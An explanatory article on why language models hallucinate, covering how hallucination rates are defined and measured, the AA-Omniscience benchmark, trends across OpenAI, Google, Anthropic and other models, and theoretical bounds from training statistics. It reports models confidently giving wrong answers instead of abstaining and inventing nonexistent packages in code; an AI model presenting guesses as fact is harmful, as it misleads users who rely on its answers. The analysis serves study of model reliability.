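# Hallucination in frontier language models: why it persists and how it affects reliance on coding assistants

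## What counts as a hallucination and how it is measured

A hallucination is a plausible but false or ungrounded statement that a language model presents as true. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A statement is ungrounded if the material the model was working from does not support it, as when a summary adds a detail missing from the document. Hallucination has persisted through several generations of models, even though each contained more knowledge than the last. Researchers variously attribute this to the statistics of learning from text, to tests and rewards that favour guessing, and to models' failure to use their internal signals of uncertainty when they answer. In software, a false statement about how a piece of code works can end up in a running program.

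A model that lacks an answer can abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or says it does not know. Abstaining at the right moments depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's or person's confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose a model gives a hundred answers, each with 80% confidence. If about 80 are right, it is well calibrated at that level, and if only 50 are, it is overconfident. A model with very little knowledge can still be well calibrated if its confidence is equally low.

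Developers first train a base model only to predict text. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Part of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the training procedure strengthens whatever scored well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes training on diverse datasets and then reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason at length before it answers. A coding assistant is any tool that uses a language model to write or explain code. It becomes a coding agent once it can run commands and edit files itself over many steps. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of a company that tests models independently, describes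 a coding test in which the agent has up to 500 turns to make a change to a real open-source project.

### Code errors and code hallucinations

Many mistakes in generated code are not hallucinations. For example, a model asked for a Python function that finds a number in a sorted list might use binary search, the standard method, which checks the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain the number, and repeats. The model might write everything correctly except the upper end of the range, using `high = len(items) - 2` instead of `high = len(items) - 1`. The function then never checks the last item, so a search for 20 in the list 3, 8, 12, 20 finds nothing. This is a code error rather than a hallucination because the algorithm is real and only the bound is wrong.

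Suppose the model begins its answer with `import bisect.fast`. Python has a module (a file of ready-made code) for binary search called `bisect`, but there is no `bisect.fast`, so the program stops at that line. This is a code hallucination because the import falsely implies that `bisect.fast` exists.

Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, make the same distinction. They start from a textbook definition of a hallucination as a response "not faithful to the facts of the world". For code, they take the facts to be the libraries and interfaces that exist, together with any context the user supplied. Code that uses a nonexistent library, function or parameter conflicts with those facts. They don't count a syntax error as a conflict and compare it to a grammatical slip. They also describe hallucinated code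 as code that would work if the imagined functions or arguments existed. By that description, the wrong bound in the binary search is not a hallucination, because no addition to any library would repair the function.

According to Miranda-Pena and colleagues, Tian and colleagues (2025) use a broader definition that includes plausible code that cannot execute or does not meet the requirements. This definition would cover the wrong bound too, and it yields more hallucinations from the same code. Even the narrower definition is hard to apply automatically. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested six older or smaller models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on three sets of Python tasks and reported non-existent library features in 8.1–40% of responses. They counted four kinds of Python error as signs of a non-existent feature. One of these, the type error, also occurs when a program tries to add a number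 to text, so the count probably includes some ordinary bugs.

### What the rate is a share of

Studies calculate hallucination rates using at least four different denominators.

The simplest denominator for a hallucination rate is the total number of questions asked. A model that gives 12 false answers to 100 questions has a rate of 12%. This rate measures how often the model would have misled a user on that set of questions, though it depends heavily on how hard the questions were.

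Another approach measures false answers as a share of only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. If the same model answered 79 of the 100 questions correctly, 21 remain, and its 12 false answers give a rate of 57%. The Decoder, a technology news site, interprets a high rate of this kind as a sign of overconfidence rather than ignorance, which is roughly right.

Studies of generated code often report hallucination rates as a share of the packages named. A package is reusable code that developers install by name from a public registry such as npm or PyPI, and a package hallucination is generated code or advice that names a package that does not exist. Spracklen and colleagues (2025), cited by Miranda-Pena and colleagues, found that 4% of the packages GPT-4 Turbo named did not exist, compared with 26% for CodeLlama 7B, a small open model. The share of responses with an invented package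 can be higher, because one response can name several packages. At 4% per package, a response that names five would include at least one invented name about 18% of the time, if the mistakes were independent.

Finally, a tester can use only requests that cannot be met, such as a request for code that calls a function the library does not have. If the model writes the code anyway for 20 of 50 such requests, its hallucination rate is 40%. Developers may rarely make impossible requests, so this rate doesn't show how often the model will hallucinate in a normal working week.

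The measured hallucination rate depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. Aigazine, a news site summarising OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from December 2025, reports that about 0.8% of claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. The rate per response is higher because a long response makes many claims, and one major error is enough for it to be counted.

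One model can therefore have very different "hallucination rates" on different tests. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's internal test put GPT-6 Astra at 4.2% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 12.2%. For a while after the launch, the announcement showed 2% and 9.4%, before OpenAI restored the original figures. That same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol on its own test, AA-Omniscience, with both models at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning before an answer. Astra hallucinated less than Sol on both tests. OpenAI has not published enough to show how much of the gap between 4.2% and 51% comes from the denominator and how much from the difficulty of the questions. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card omits even the number of test items.

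### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience has the advantage that its formulas and most of its method are public. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped those that were ambiguous or too dependent on a particular text. Each question has one short, exact answer. In one software question, the model must name the type of error JavaScript throws when a program applies `delete` to `super.prop`. The developers also tested the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult.

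The model under test has no access to search, documents or other tools. It is told to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is not precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. A response counts as "not attempted" only if it gives no answer at all, so a model that says it is unsure and then offers 28.0 as its best guess would be penalized as if it had given no caveat.

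Write *c* for the number of correct responses, *p* for partially correct, *i* for incorrect and *a* for abstentions. Jackson and colleagues then define three measures:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

They called the last of these the Omniscience Index; Artificial Analysis now calls it the net score. It runs from −100 to 100. A correct answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, so a guess raises the expected score only if it has a better than even chance of being right. A model that abstained from every question would score 0, which in November 2025 would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested. All of the tested models attempted at least 42% of the questions.

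Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1 on October 27, 2026, with 3,000 questions on the same number of topics as before. The company removed the 600 questions it had made public and others that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected those that were ambiguous or wrong. It also changed the grading model. Net scores fell by 2 points on average, but the median fall was only 0.6, which suggests that a few models' scores fell a lot while most barely changed. Artificial Analysis warns against directly comparing scores from the two versions.

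Both versions measure what a model can recall unaided on hard questions. Most questions people ask are easier, and a coding agent may be able to read the documentation or run code to check its answer. The scores are therefore better for identifying which models guess than for estimating how often any of them will be wrong in ordinary use.

### Two models compared

In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' results page for the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives 12 wrong answers per hundred questions, which leaves 9 abstentions or partial answers. The hallucination rate is therefore 12 of the 21 responses that were not correct, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between about 51% and 63%.

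Fable 5.2's result also carries a "fallback" label. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested an earlier model, Fable 5, that June, it explained that Anthropic's fallback mechanism can pass questions flagged for safety to another Claude model. This happened in about 8% of tasks across all its tests, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. A small part of Fable 5.2's score may likewise come from a different model's answers.

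Compare it with an invented model that is far more cautious, with 50 correct answers, 2 wrong ones and 48 abstentions.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Invented cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 50 |
| Wrong | 12 | 2 |
| Neither right nor wrong | 9 | 48 |
| Net score | 67 | 48 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 12% | 2% |
| Wrong, as a share of responses that were not correct (hallucination rate) | 57% | 4% |
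| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers together | 13% | 4% |

Fable's hallucination rate is about fourteen times the cautious model's, but 13% of its definite answers are wrong, against 4% of the cautious model's. The rate can even rise when a model improves. If a later Fable answered six of its nine unresolved questions correctly and nothing else changed, it would have 85 right, 12 wrong and 3 neither, and its hallucination rate would rise to 12/15, or 80%. A low rate also does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' page, at 8%.

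The net score avoids these oddities, but it assumes that a wrong answer does exactly as much harm as a right one does good, which is true of few real jobs. If a wrong answer does *w* times as much harm, Fable scores 79 − 12*w* per hundred questions and the cautious model scores 50 − 2*w*. Fable is the better choice until *w* reaches 2.9, where the two are equal, and the cautious model is better after that. At *w* = 10, Fable does more harm than good, scoring −41 against the cautious model's 30. Even Artificial Analysis does not use the net score in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination (one minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. On that formula the two models are almost level, with about 10.0 points for Fable and 9.8 for the cautious model out of a possible 15.

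A developer who wants the name of a command-line option and will try it at once loses only a few seconds to a wrong answer, and so should prefer Fable, which will be right far more often. The same developer should prefer the cautious model when asking for an option to a command that deletes records from a live database, as should a nurse checking a maximum dose. Abstaining is also less of a drawback when the answer can be found another way. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge and low hallucination rates may suit systems with search tools, since a model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can look the answer up. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that launched the test, holds that models should never make up facts but that an attempt at a new feature can be useful even if it might not work. That is reasonable as long as somebody runs the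 code and the failure is visible. An import of a missing module usually fails visibly, but the wrong bound in the binary search can go unnoticed until someone looks for the last item in the list.

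## How often successive models have hallucinated since 2023

Newer language models usually answer more factual questions correctly than older ones, but they have not become steadily less likely to guess. Between August 2025 and September 2026, the hallucination rate of OpenAI's leading models fell sharply, rose above its starting point, then fell sharply again. The rate for Google's models fell from about 90% to below 10% in under a year, while the rate for Anthropic's rose gradually.

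Most of these figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test that Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025 and also ran on older models. Its leaderboard has no results for models from 2023. The oldest model listed, Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024, had a hallucination rate of 78%.

### OpenAI's reasoning models in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which it had trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) compares them with an older reasoning model, o1, on two sets of short factual questions. PersonQA covers publicly available facts about people, and SimpleQA has about four thousand questions on varied subjects.

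| Per 100 questions | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: correct | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| PersonQA: wrong | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| PersonQA: neither | 37 | 8 | 16 |
| SimpleQA: correct | 47 | 49 | 20 |
| SimpleQA: wrong | 44 | 51 | 79 |
| SimpleQA: neither | 9 | 0 | 1 |

OpenAI published the correct and wrong figures without stating what they are percentages of. The "neither" rows are based on the assumption that both are percentages of all questions. The figures are consistent with this, since no pair adds up to more than 100 and o3's pair on SimpleQA adds up to exactly 100.

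On PersonQA, o3 gave 12 more correct answers per hundred questions than o1 and 17 more wrong ones, largely because it attempted questions that o1 would not have answered. OpenAI similarly said that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more accurate and more inaccurate ones, but that understanding the cause would take more research. The gap between o1 and o3 was smaller on SimpleQA, where o1 already attempted about nine questions in ten. On both tests, o4-mini did worse than the other two models, which OpenAI expected because smaller models have less knowledge of the world.

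The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that PersonQA is an internal test and that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details about it. He doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines. Independent testing on AA-Omniscience has since found the same pattern, with hallucination rates of 69% for o1 and 87% for o3. These rates are calculated by dividing a model's hallucinations by the number of questions it failed to answer correctly. Calculated the same way, OpenAI's PersonQA figures give rates of 30% for o1 and 80% for o3.

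The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience changed little with GPT-5, released that August, and was 82% at high reasoning effort. It fell to 51% with GPT-5.1 three months later.

### Successive models on AA-Omniscience version 1

The table below lists three developers' models in order of release, all tested on version 1 of the test. The last column gives the hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. The other columns are per hundred questions, calculated from the published scores, and may not add up to 100 because of rounding. Most scores come from Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard as of March 2026. Those for GPT-5.5 date from April 2026 and those for Claude Opus 4.1 from November 2025.

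| Model (reasoning effort) | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 35 | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| OpenAI o3 | 38 | 54 | 8 | 87% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 41 | 49 | 11 | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 38 | 32 | 30 | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 (extra high) | 44 | 45 | 11 | 80% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (extra high) | 52 | 42 | 6 | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | 53 | 8 | 87% |
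| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 56 | 40 | 4 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (reasoning on) | 46 | 32 | 22 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (maximum) | 46 | 33 | 21 | 61% |

The share of correct answers mostly rises from one model to the next, because later models know more. The hallucination rate depends on what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, and it changes sharply between models released months apart. A developer's training knowledge is unlikely to change that much so quickly. More likely causes are changes in post-training and how much reasoning each model did, which also varies between the rows.

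OpenAI's results changed the most from one model to the next. GPT-5.1 gave 17 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than GPT-5, but also 3 fewer correct ones. GPT-5.2 then gave 6 more correct answers and 13 more wrong ones, although part of that increase reflects its higher effort setting. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model on the leaderboard, but it gave wrong answers to about 86% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. By September, the rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

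Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, was a large advance in knowledge. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that it was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4, the previous leader, and had a net score of 13, compared with 4.8 for the next best model. It gave 13 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its hallucination rate was slightly higher because it almost never abstained from questions it couldn't answer correctly.

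Gemini 3.1 Pro, released a few months later, gave 18 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than Gemini 3 Pro and less than one fewer correct answer, so it seems to have abstained mainly where the older model had been wrong. The added caution may have lost somewhat more correct answers than this comparison shows, since any new facts the model had learned would have offset some of the loss. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points, which implies a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 91% on the March leaderboard. Other models' scores also moved by a point or two after launch, so differences that small mean little.

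Anthropic's models show how misleading the rate can be without the other columns. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first leaderboard because it abstained so often. The rates of its successors are 12 or 13 points higher, but their wrong answers barely increased, from 31 per hundred questions to 32 and then 33. They answered 10 more questions correctly and abstained less, which left fewer responses in the denominator. (The March leaderboard also lists 0% for Opus 4.1. Its underlying data have no entry for that model, so the zero is probably a missing value.)

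Caution may have reduced accuracy more at xAI. Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64% and an accuracy of 41%. In April 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed a version of Grok 4.20 with the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 17%. Its net score was outside the top three, so that score was at most 20. With a 17% hallucination rate, this means its accuracy was at most about 32%. Grok 4.20 answered at least 9 fewer questions per hundred correctly than Grok 4. It may have declined some questions it could have answered correctly and lacked the facts for others.

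### Gemini 4 and its rivals on version 1.1

When Google released Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the model's gains to fewer hallucinations and stronger performance as an agent. Argon's hallucination rate at high effort is 4% on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which was introduced four weeks later. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 50%, but that was on version 1, so the two figures are not exactly comparable. The revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' net scores, typically by less than a point, so it is unlikely to explain much of the drop.

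Argon had a low hallucination rate, but it left many questions without a full answer. Claude Fable 5.2, at different effort settings, holds the three best net scores on Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, the lowest of which is 64. Argon's net score can be no higher than that, so its accuracy is at most about 66%. It must therefore have abstained from, or only partly answered, about a third of the questions or more, compared with 9 in a hundred for Fable 5.2 at maximum effort. But at a hallucination rate of 4%, Argon gave at most about 4 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with Fable's 12.

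Google's next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, released on October 28, guessed a little more than Argon. Its hallucination rate was 11%, up from Argon's 4%, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Carbon was still the best model on AA-Omniscience at the time, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported, and it scored 9 points higher than Argon on the company's overall index. The hallucination rate has so little weight in that index that the extra guessing lowered Carbon's score by only about a third of a point.

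Other leading models guess far more often. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% at maximum effort. In November, Artificial Analysis measured 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort, close to Fable 5.2's 57%. Fable has extensive knowledge but is still less cautious than Argon. By the autumn of 2026, it was possible to build a model that rarely guessed, but most leading developers had not done so.

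### Larger models

Jackson and colleagues found that models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learned in training, are clearly more accurate but do not consistently hallucinate less. Some small models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, had better net scores than models of similar or larger size.

Comparing models of different sizes from the same family removes some of the other differences between them. The scores below are again from version 1, in March 2026. The Qwen3.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, have 4, 27 and 397 billion parameters. Anthropic does not publish its models' sizes, but Haiku is its smallest line here and Opus its largest.

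| Model, with reasoning on | Correct per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 13 | 70 | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 21 | 63 | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 31 | 61 | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 32 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 32 | 60% |

In both families, the largest model answered the most questions correctly but also had the highest hallucination rate. Among the Qwen models, the number of wrong answers still fell with size, because the larger models had fewer questions to guess at. Among the Claude models, the number of wrong answers rose with size and then levelled off. Haiku, the smallest Claude model, declined to answer most of the questions it could not answer correctly.

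Whether OpenAI was right that smaller models hallucinate more therefore depends on the denominator. As a share of all questions, o4-mini gave more wrong answers than o3 on both PersonQA and AA-Omniscience, where the figures were about 60 per hundred against 54. But as a share of the AA-Omniscience responses that were not correct, o4-mini gave fewer wrong answers, 80% against 87%. It was wrong more often overall because it answered fewer questions correctly, even though it abstained on a slightly larger share of the rest.

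Very small models often have the lowest hallucination rates. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B at 1%, lower than every leading model then available. Developers can evidently train even a very small model to abstain, but a model that knows little will then answer few of the questions people ask.

Making a model bigger reduces the number of questions it is likely to guess at, but does little to change how it responds to those that remain. Hallucinated package names follow a partly different pattern, because a model can invent one while writing code, without having been asked a question.

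### Longer reasoning

Many current models let the user set how much the model reasons before answering. More reasoning might reduce hallucination by giving the model time to detect its own uncertainty, or increase it by giving the model time to construct a plausible but false answer. Both outcomes occur in the March 2026 leaderboard, which has results for many models at more than one setting.

| Model and settings compared | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
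|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning off → on | 41% → 46% | 75% → 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning off → on | 14% → 17% | 25% → 26% |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off → high | 29% → 38% | 90% → 51% |
| GPT-5.2, medium → extra high | 38% → 44% | 61% → 80% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low → high | 47% → 56% | 85% → 91% |
| Kimi K2.5, reasoning off → on | 23% → 34% | 48% → 65% |

Reasoning cut GPT-5.1's wrong answers from 64 to 32 per hundred questions. For GPT-5.2, going from medium to extra-high effort added about 6 correct answers and 7 wrong ones. A user who valued a correct answer as much as they minded a wrong one would have been slightly better off at medium effort, which is also cheaper.

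Reasoning's effect on the hallucination rate varies by developer. The leaderboard has seven Claude models with reasoning both on and off, and reasoning lowered the rate in six of them. Among five Gemini models with two reasoning settings, more reasoning raised the rate in four. This suggests that reasoning has no fixed effect on honesty about gaps in knowledge. Developers may reward different behaviour when they train models to reason, but the scores alone can't confirm that.

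Leaving aside the minimal setting, every OpenAI model with results at two or more reasoning effort levels had its highest hallucination rate at the highest level. GPT-5's rate was 86% with minimal reasoning, 76% at low effort, 80% at medium and 82% at high. GPT-5 mini's rate fell from 88% with minimal reasoning to 42% at medium effort, then rose to 54% at high. Moving from medium to high effort gave GPT-5 mini 2 more correct answers per hundred questions, but also 8 more wrong ones.

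Results for recent models are just as mixed. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% at medium effort, compared with 11% at high effort when it launched. Claude Fable 5.2 changed little with more effort. It gave about 13 wrong answers per hundred questions at high and extra-high effort and about 12 at maximum effort, while its accuracy rose from 77% to 79%.

These results come from questions that test memory, where reasoning can supply little of the information a model lacks. Reasoning can help a model check the steps of a calculation, but it can't recover a date the model never learned. More reasoning reliably helped the models retrieve facts they had learned, and accuracy rose in every comparison in the table. Only some models also became better at recognising questions they couldn't answer.

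### Web search

Search could help more than reasoning, because it brings in facts that a model never learned. AA-Omniscience tests models without search tools, so its scores don't measure how much those tools would help. But Jackson and colleagues argue that a poorly calibrated model may fail to call its tools when it needs them and call them unnecessarily at other times.

If models searched only when they would otherwise have abstained, Gemini 3 Pro would have looked up at most 4 of the 44 questions per hundred that it failed to answer correctly, and guessed at the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have looked up as many as 22 of the 45 it failed to answer correctly. The same search tool could therefore correct far more of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures, even though the two models knew about the same amount without it.

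A developer can require a search before every factual answer instead of relying on the model's judgement, though this takes extra time and money. The model must still search for the right thing. In the article that launched AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about "MCP", which in context clearly refers to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. A model with no information about the protocol might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead, find accurate pages about that, and still give a false answer.

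A model can misreport a document's contents even when it has the right document. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work run by Artificial Analysis, checks a model's work against the task's source documents and gives no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. Similarly, a legal assistant with search can find the right case and still misreport the court's decision.

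## The view that training on text makes some false answers unavoidable

Some researchers trace hallucination to the first stage of training, when a base model learns to predict text. They argue that a model that predicts well will generate some false statements even if all its training text was true. Post-training can remove many of these errors, but it has to counteract what the model learned first.

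*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave an early proof of this kind. One of its examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should offer "sandwich" after "tuna" because people often write sentences like this. But if a model makes up the whole sentence, it will almost certainly be false, since there are far more possible lunches than real ones. To predict new text well, the model must assign some probability to lunches that its training text never mentioned, and it cannot distinguish the ones that took place from the ones that didn't.

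Kalai and Vempala call facts like these arbitrary, because no rule connects them to anything else in the training data. They contrast arbitrary facts with systematic ones, such as 17 being less than 252,395, which a model can work out once it has learned the rule. Their proof covers only arbitrary facts.

### The "is it valid?" task

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a more general version in *Nature* in April 2026. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* compares generating a valid text with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given text is valid. Three of the four authors work or worked at OpenAI, and the fourth is Vempala.

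The task starts from a set of plausible texts, some valid and the rest containing errors. Half of the test items are valid texts sampled from the same distribution as the training data. The other half are errors picked at random, each equally likely. A language model can be used for this task without further training because it already assigns a probability to every text. A text is classified as valid if its probability is above one divided by the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise.

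Kalai and colleagues prove that for any language model:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the texts the model generates that contain errors.
- err_iiv is the share of "is it valid?" items that the model misclassifies.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts. For arbitrary facts |V|/|E| is usually tiny, because there are many ways to be wrong.
- δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that does.

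The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately:

1. Above the threshold, the model wrongly accepts every erroneous text. Each one makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. The model's false output here is therefore at least twice its classification error.
2. Below the threshold, the model wrongly rejects every valid text. Valid texts fill half the test, so twice the classification error here equals the share of the training distribution that lies below the threshold.
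3. The share of the model's own output below the threshold is the same, to within δ. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of it is false.
4. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

Suppose the only plausible texts are the 365 possible birthdays of one person, and the model has no information about which is right. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half of the test. Since every date is below the threshold, δ is zero. The bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is almost exactly the model's error rate if it picks a date at random.

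The δ term is a weak measure of calibration because it compares the model's probabilities with the training distribution at only one threshold. A model that knows nothing can still have a δ of zero, as the birthday example shows. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If 70% of a model's output lay above the threshold but only 60% of the training distribution did, scaling down the probabilities above the threshold by the same factor would improve the model's predictions. Training should lead to such a simple change, as long as the model is flexible enough to make it.

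### Facts that appear only once

To get a number from the theorem, we need to know how often a model must fail the "is it valid?" test. For arbitrary facts, this depends on how much of the training distribution is missing from the training data, which can be estimated with a method from Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 12 of them are of species that appear only once in the log. Turing's method estimates a 12% chance that the next sighting will be of a new species, because 12 of the 100 sightings would each look new when compared with the other 99.

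Kalai and colleagues apply this to questions and answers. A singleton is a question answered exactly once in the training data, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, *N*. If 80 of 100 examples give Einstein's birthday and the other 20 each give a different person's birthday, the singleton rate is 20%, even though 20 of the 21 questions are singletons.

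The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* connects the singleton rate to the "is it valid?" test. If the training data never gives a person's birthday, the model's output cannot depend on the true date. One can therefore treat the date as if it were drawn at random after training, and on average the model will classify possible answers to that question no better than a coin toss. Its classification error on missing facts is about half their share of the training distribution. The theorem doubles this error to get the whole share, which the singleton rate estimates.

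With a probability of at least 99%, the result is:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The 2 is the number of valid responses to each question, the right answer and "I don't know". The table applies the bound to birthdays, with 364 wrong dates, a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0.

| | 100 million examples | 1 million examples |
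|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Minus 2/364 | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Minus (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* | 1.5 points | 11.8 points |
| Lowest possible error rate | 18.0% | 7.7% |

These error rates are shares of all responses, including abstentions, when questions come up as often as they do in the training distribution. The figure for one million examples is lower because a smaller sample gives a less certain estimate of what is missing, which weakens the theorem's guarantee. It doesn't mean that less data makes a model more truthful.

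The supplement also describes a calibrated model that comes close to this minimum. It memorises every answer in the training data. For other questions, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%. The singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve on arbitrary facts.

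The theory explains why models rarely get capital cities wrong. Most capitals appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the bound does not require any errors. The same is true of celebrities' birthdays. But the date of a private person's death may appear in only one obituary, and a town council's small decisions may appear only in the minutes of one meeting. A dataset with many facts like these probably omits many similar ones, and the omitted facts are the ones a calibrated model will get wrong.

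### Invented citations and other errors

Invented citations were among the best-known early hallucinations, but the singleton rate does not explain them well. Authors want people to find their work, so even an uncited paper usually appears on a CV, a university page and several indexes. Kalai and Vempala concluded that inventing references was not statistically necessary, and suggested that limited capacity might be the cause, since a model also has to store many other kinds of information.

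Kalai and colleagues develop this into a separate explanation, which they call a poor model. A type of model may be unable to represent a pattern however much data it is trained on, or it may be able to represent the pattern but have learned it badly. Their clearest example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If half of the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time.

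Modern models have a similar difficulty with spelling, because they process text in chunks called tokens instead of single letters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, reports that DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. A better model can fix this kind of error, but not errors about facts missing from the training data, such as a person's birthday.

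The poor-model explanation is plausible for citations, but Kalai and colleagues did not test it on them. The names of popular packages appear many times in training data, so the singleton rate is unlikely to explain why models invent packages when a well-known one would work.

Other errors have simpler causes. Models can repeat falsehoods from their training data, misread questions unlike those they were trained on, or attempt problems no computer could solve in a reasonable time.

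### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the much stronger claim that every computable language model, meaning any model a computer can run, will hallucinate regardless of its design or training data. In their mathematical setting, each question has exactly one correct answer, and a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question incorrectly.

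Xu and colleagues' proof uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They set up a table with a row for every model at every stage of its training and a column for every possible question. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than the first row's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than the second row's answer, and so on, so every row is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question also differs from the answers in all earlier rows, every row is wrong on infinitely many questions. They conclude that a model cannot eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own work.

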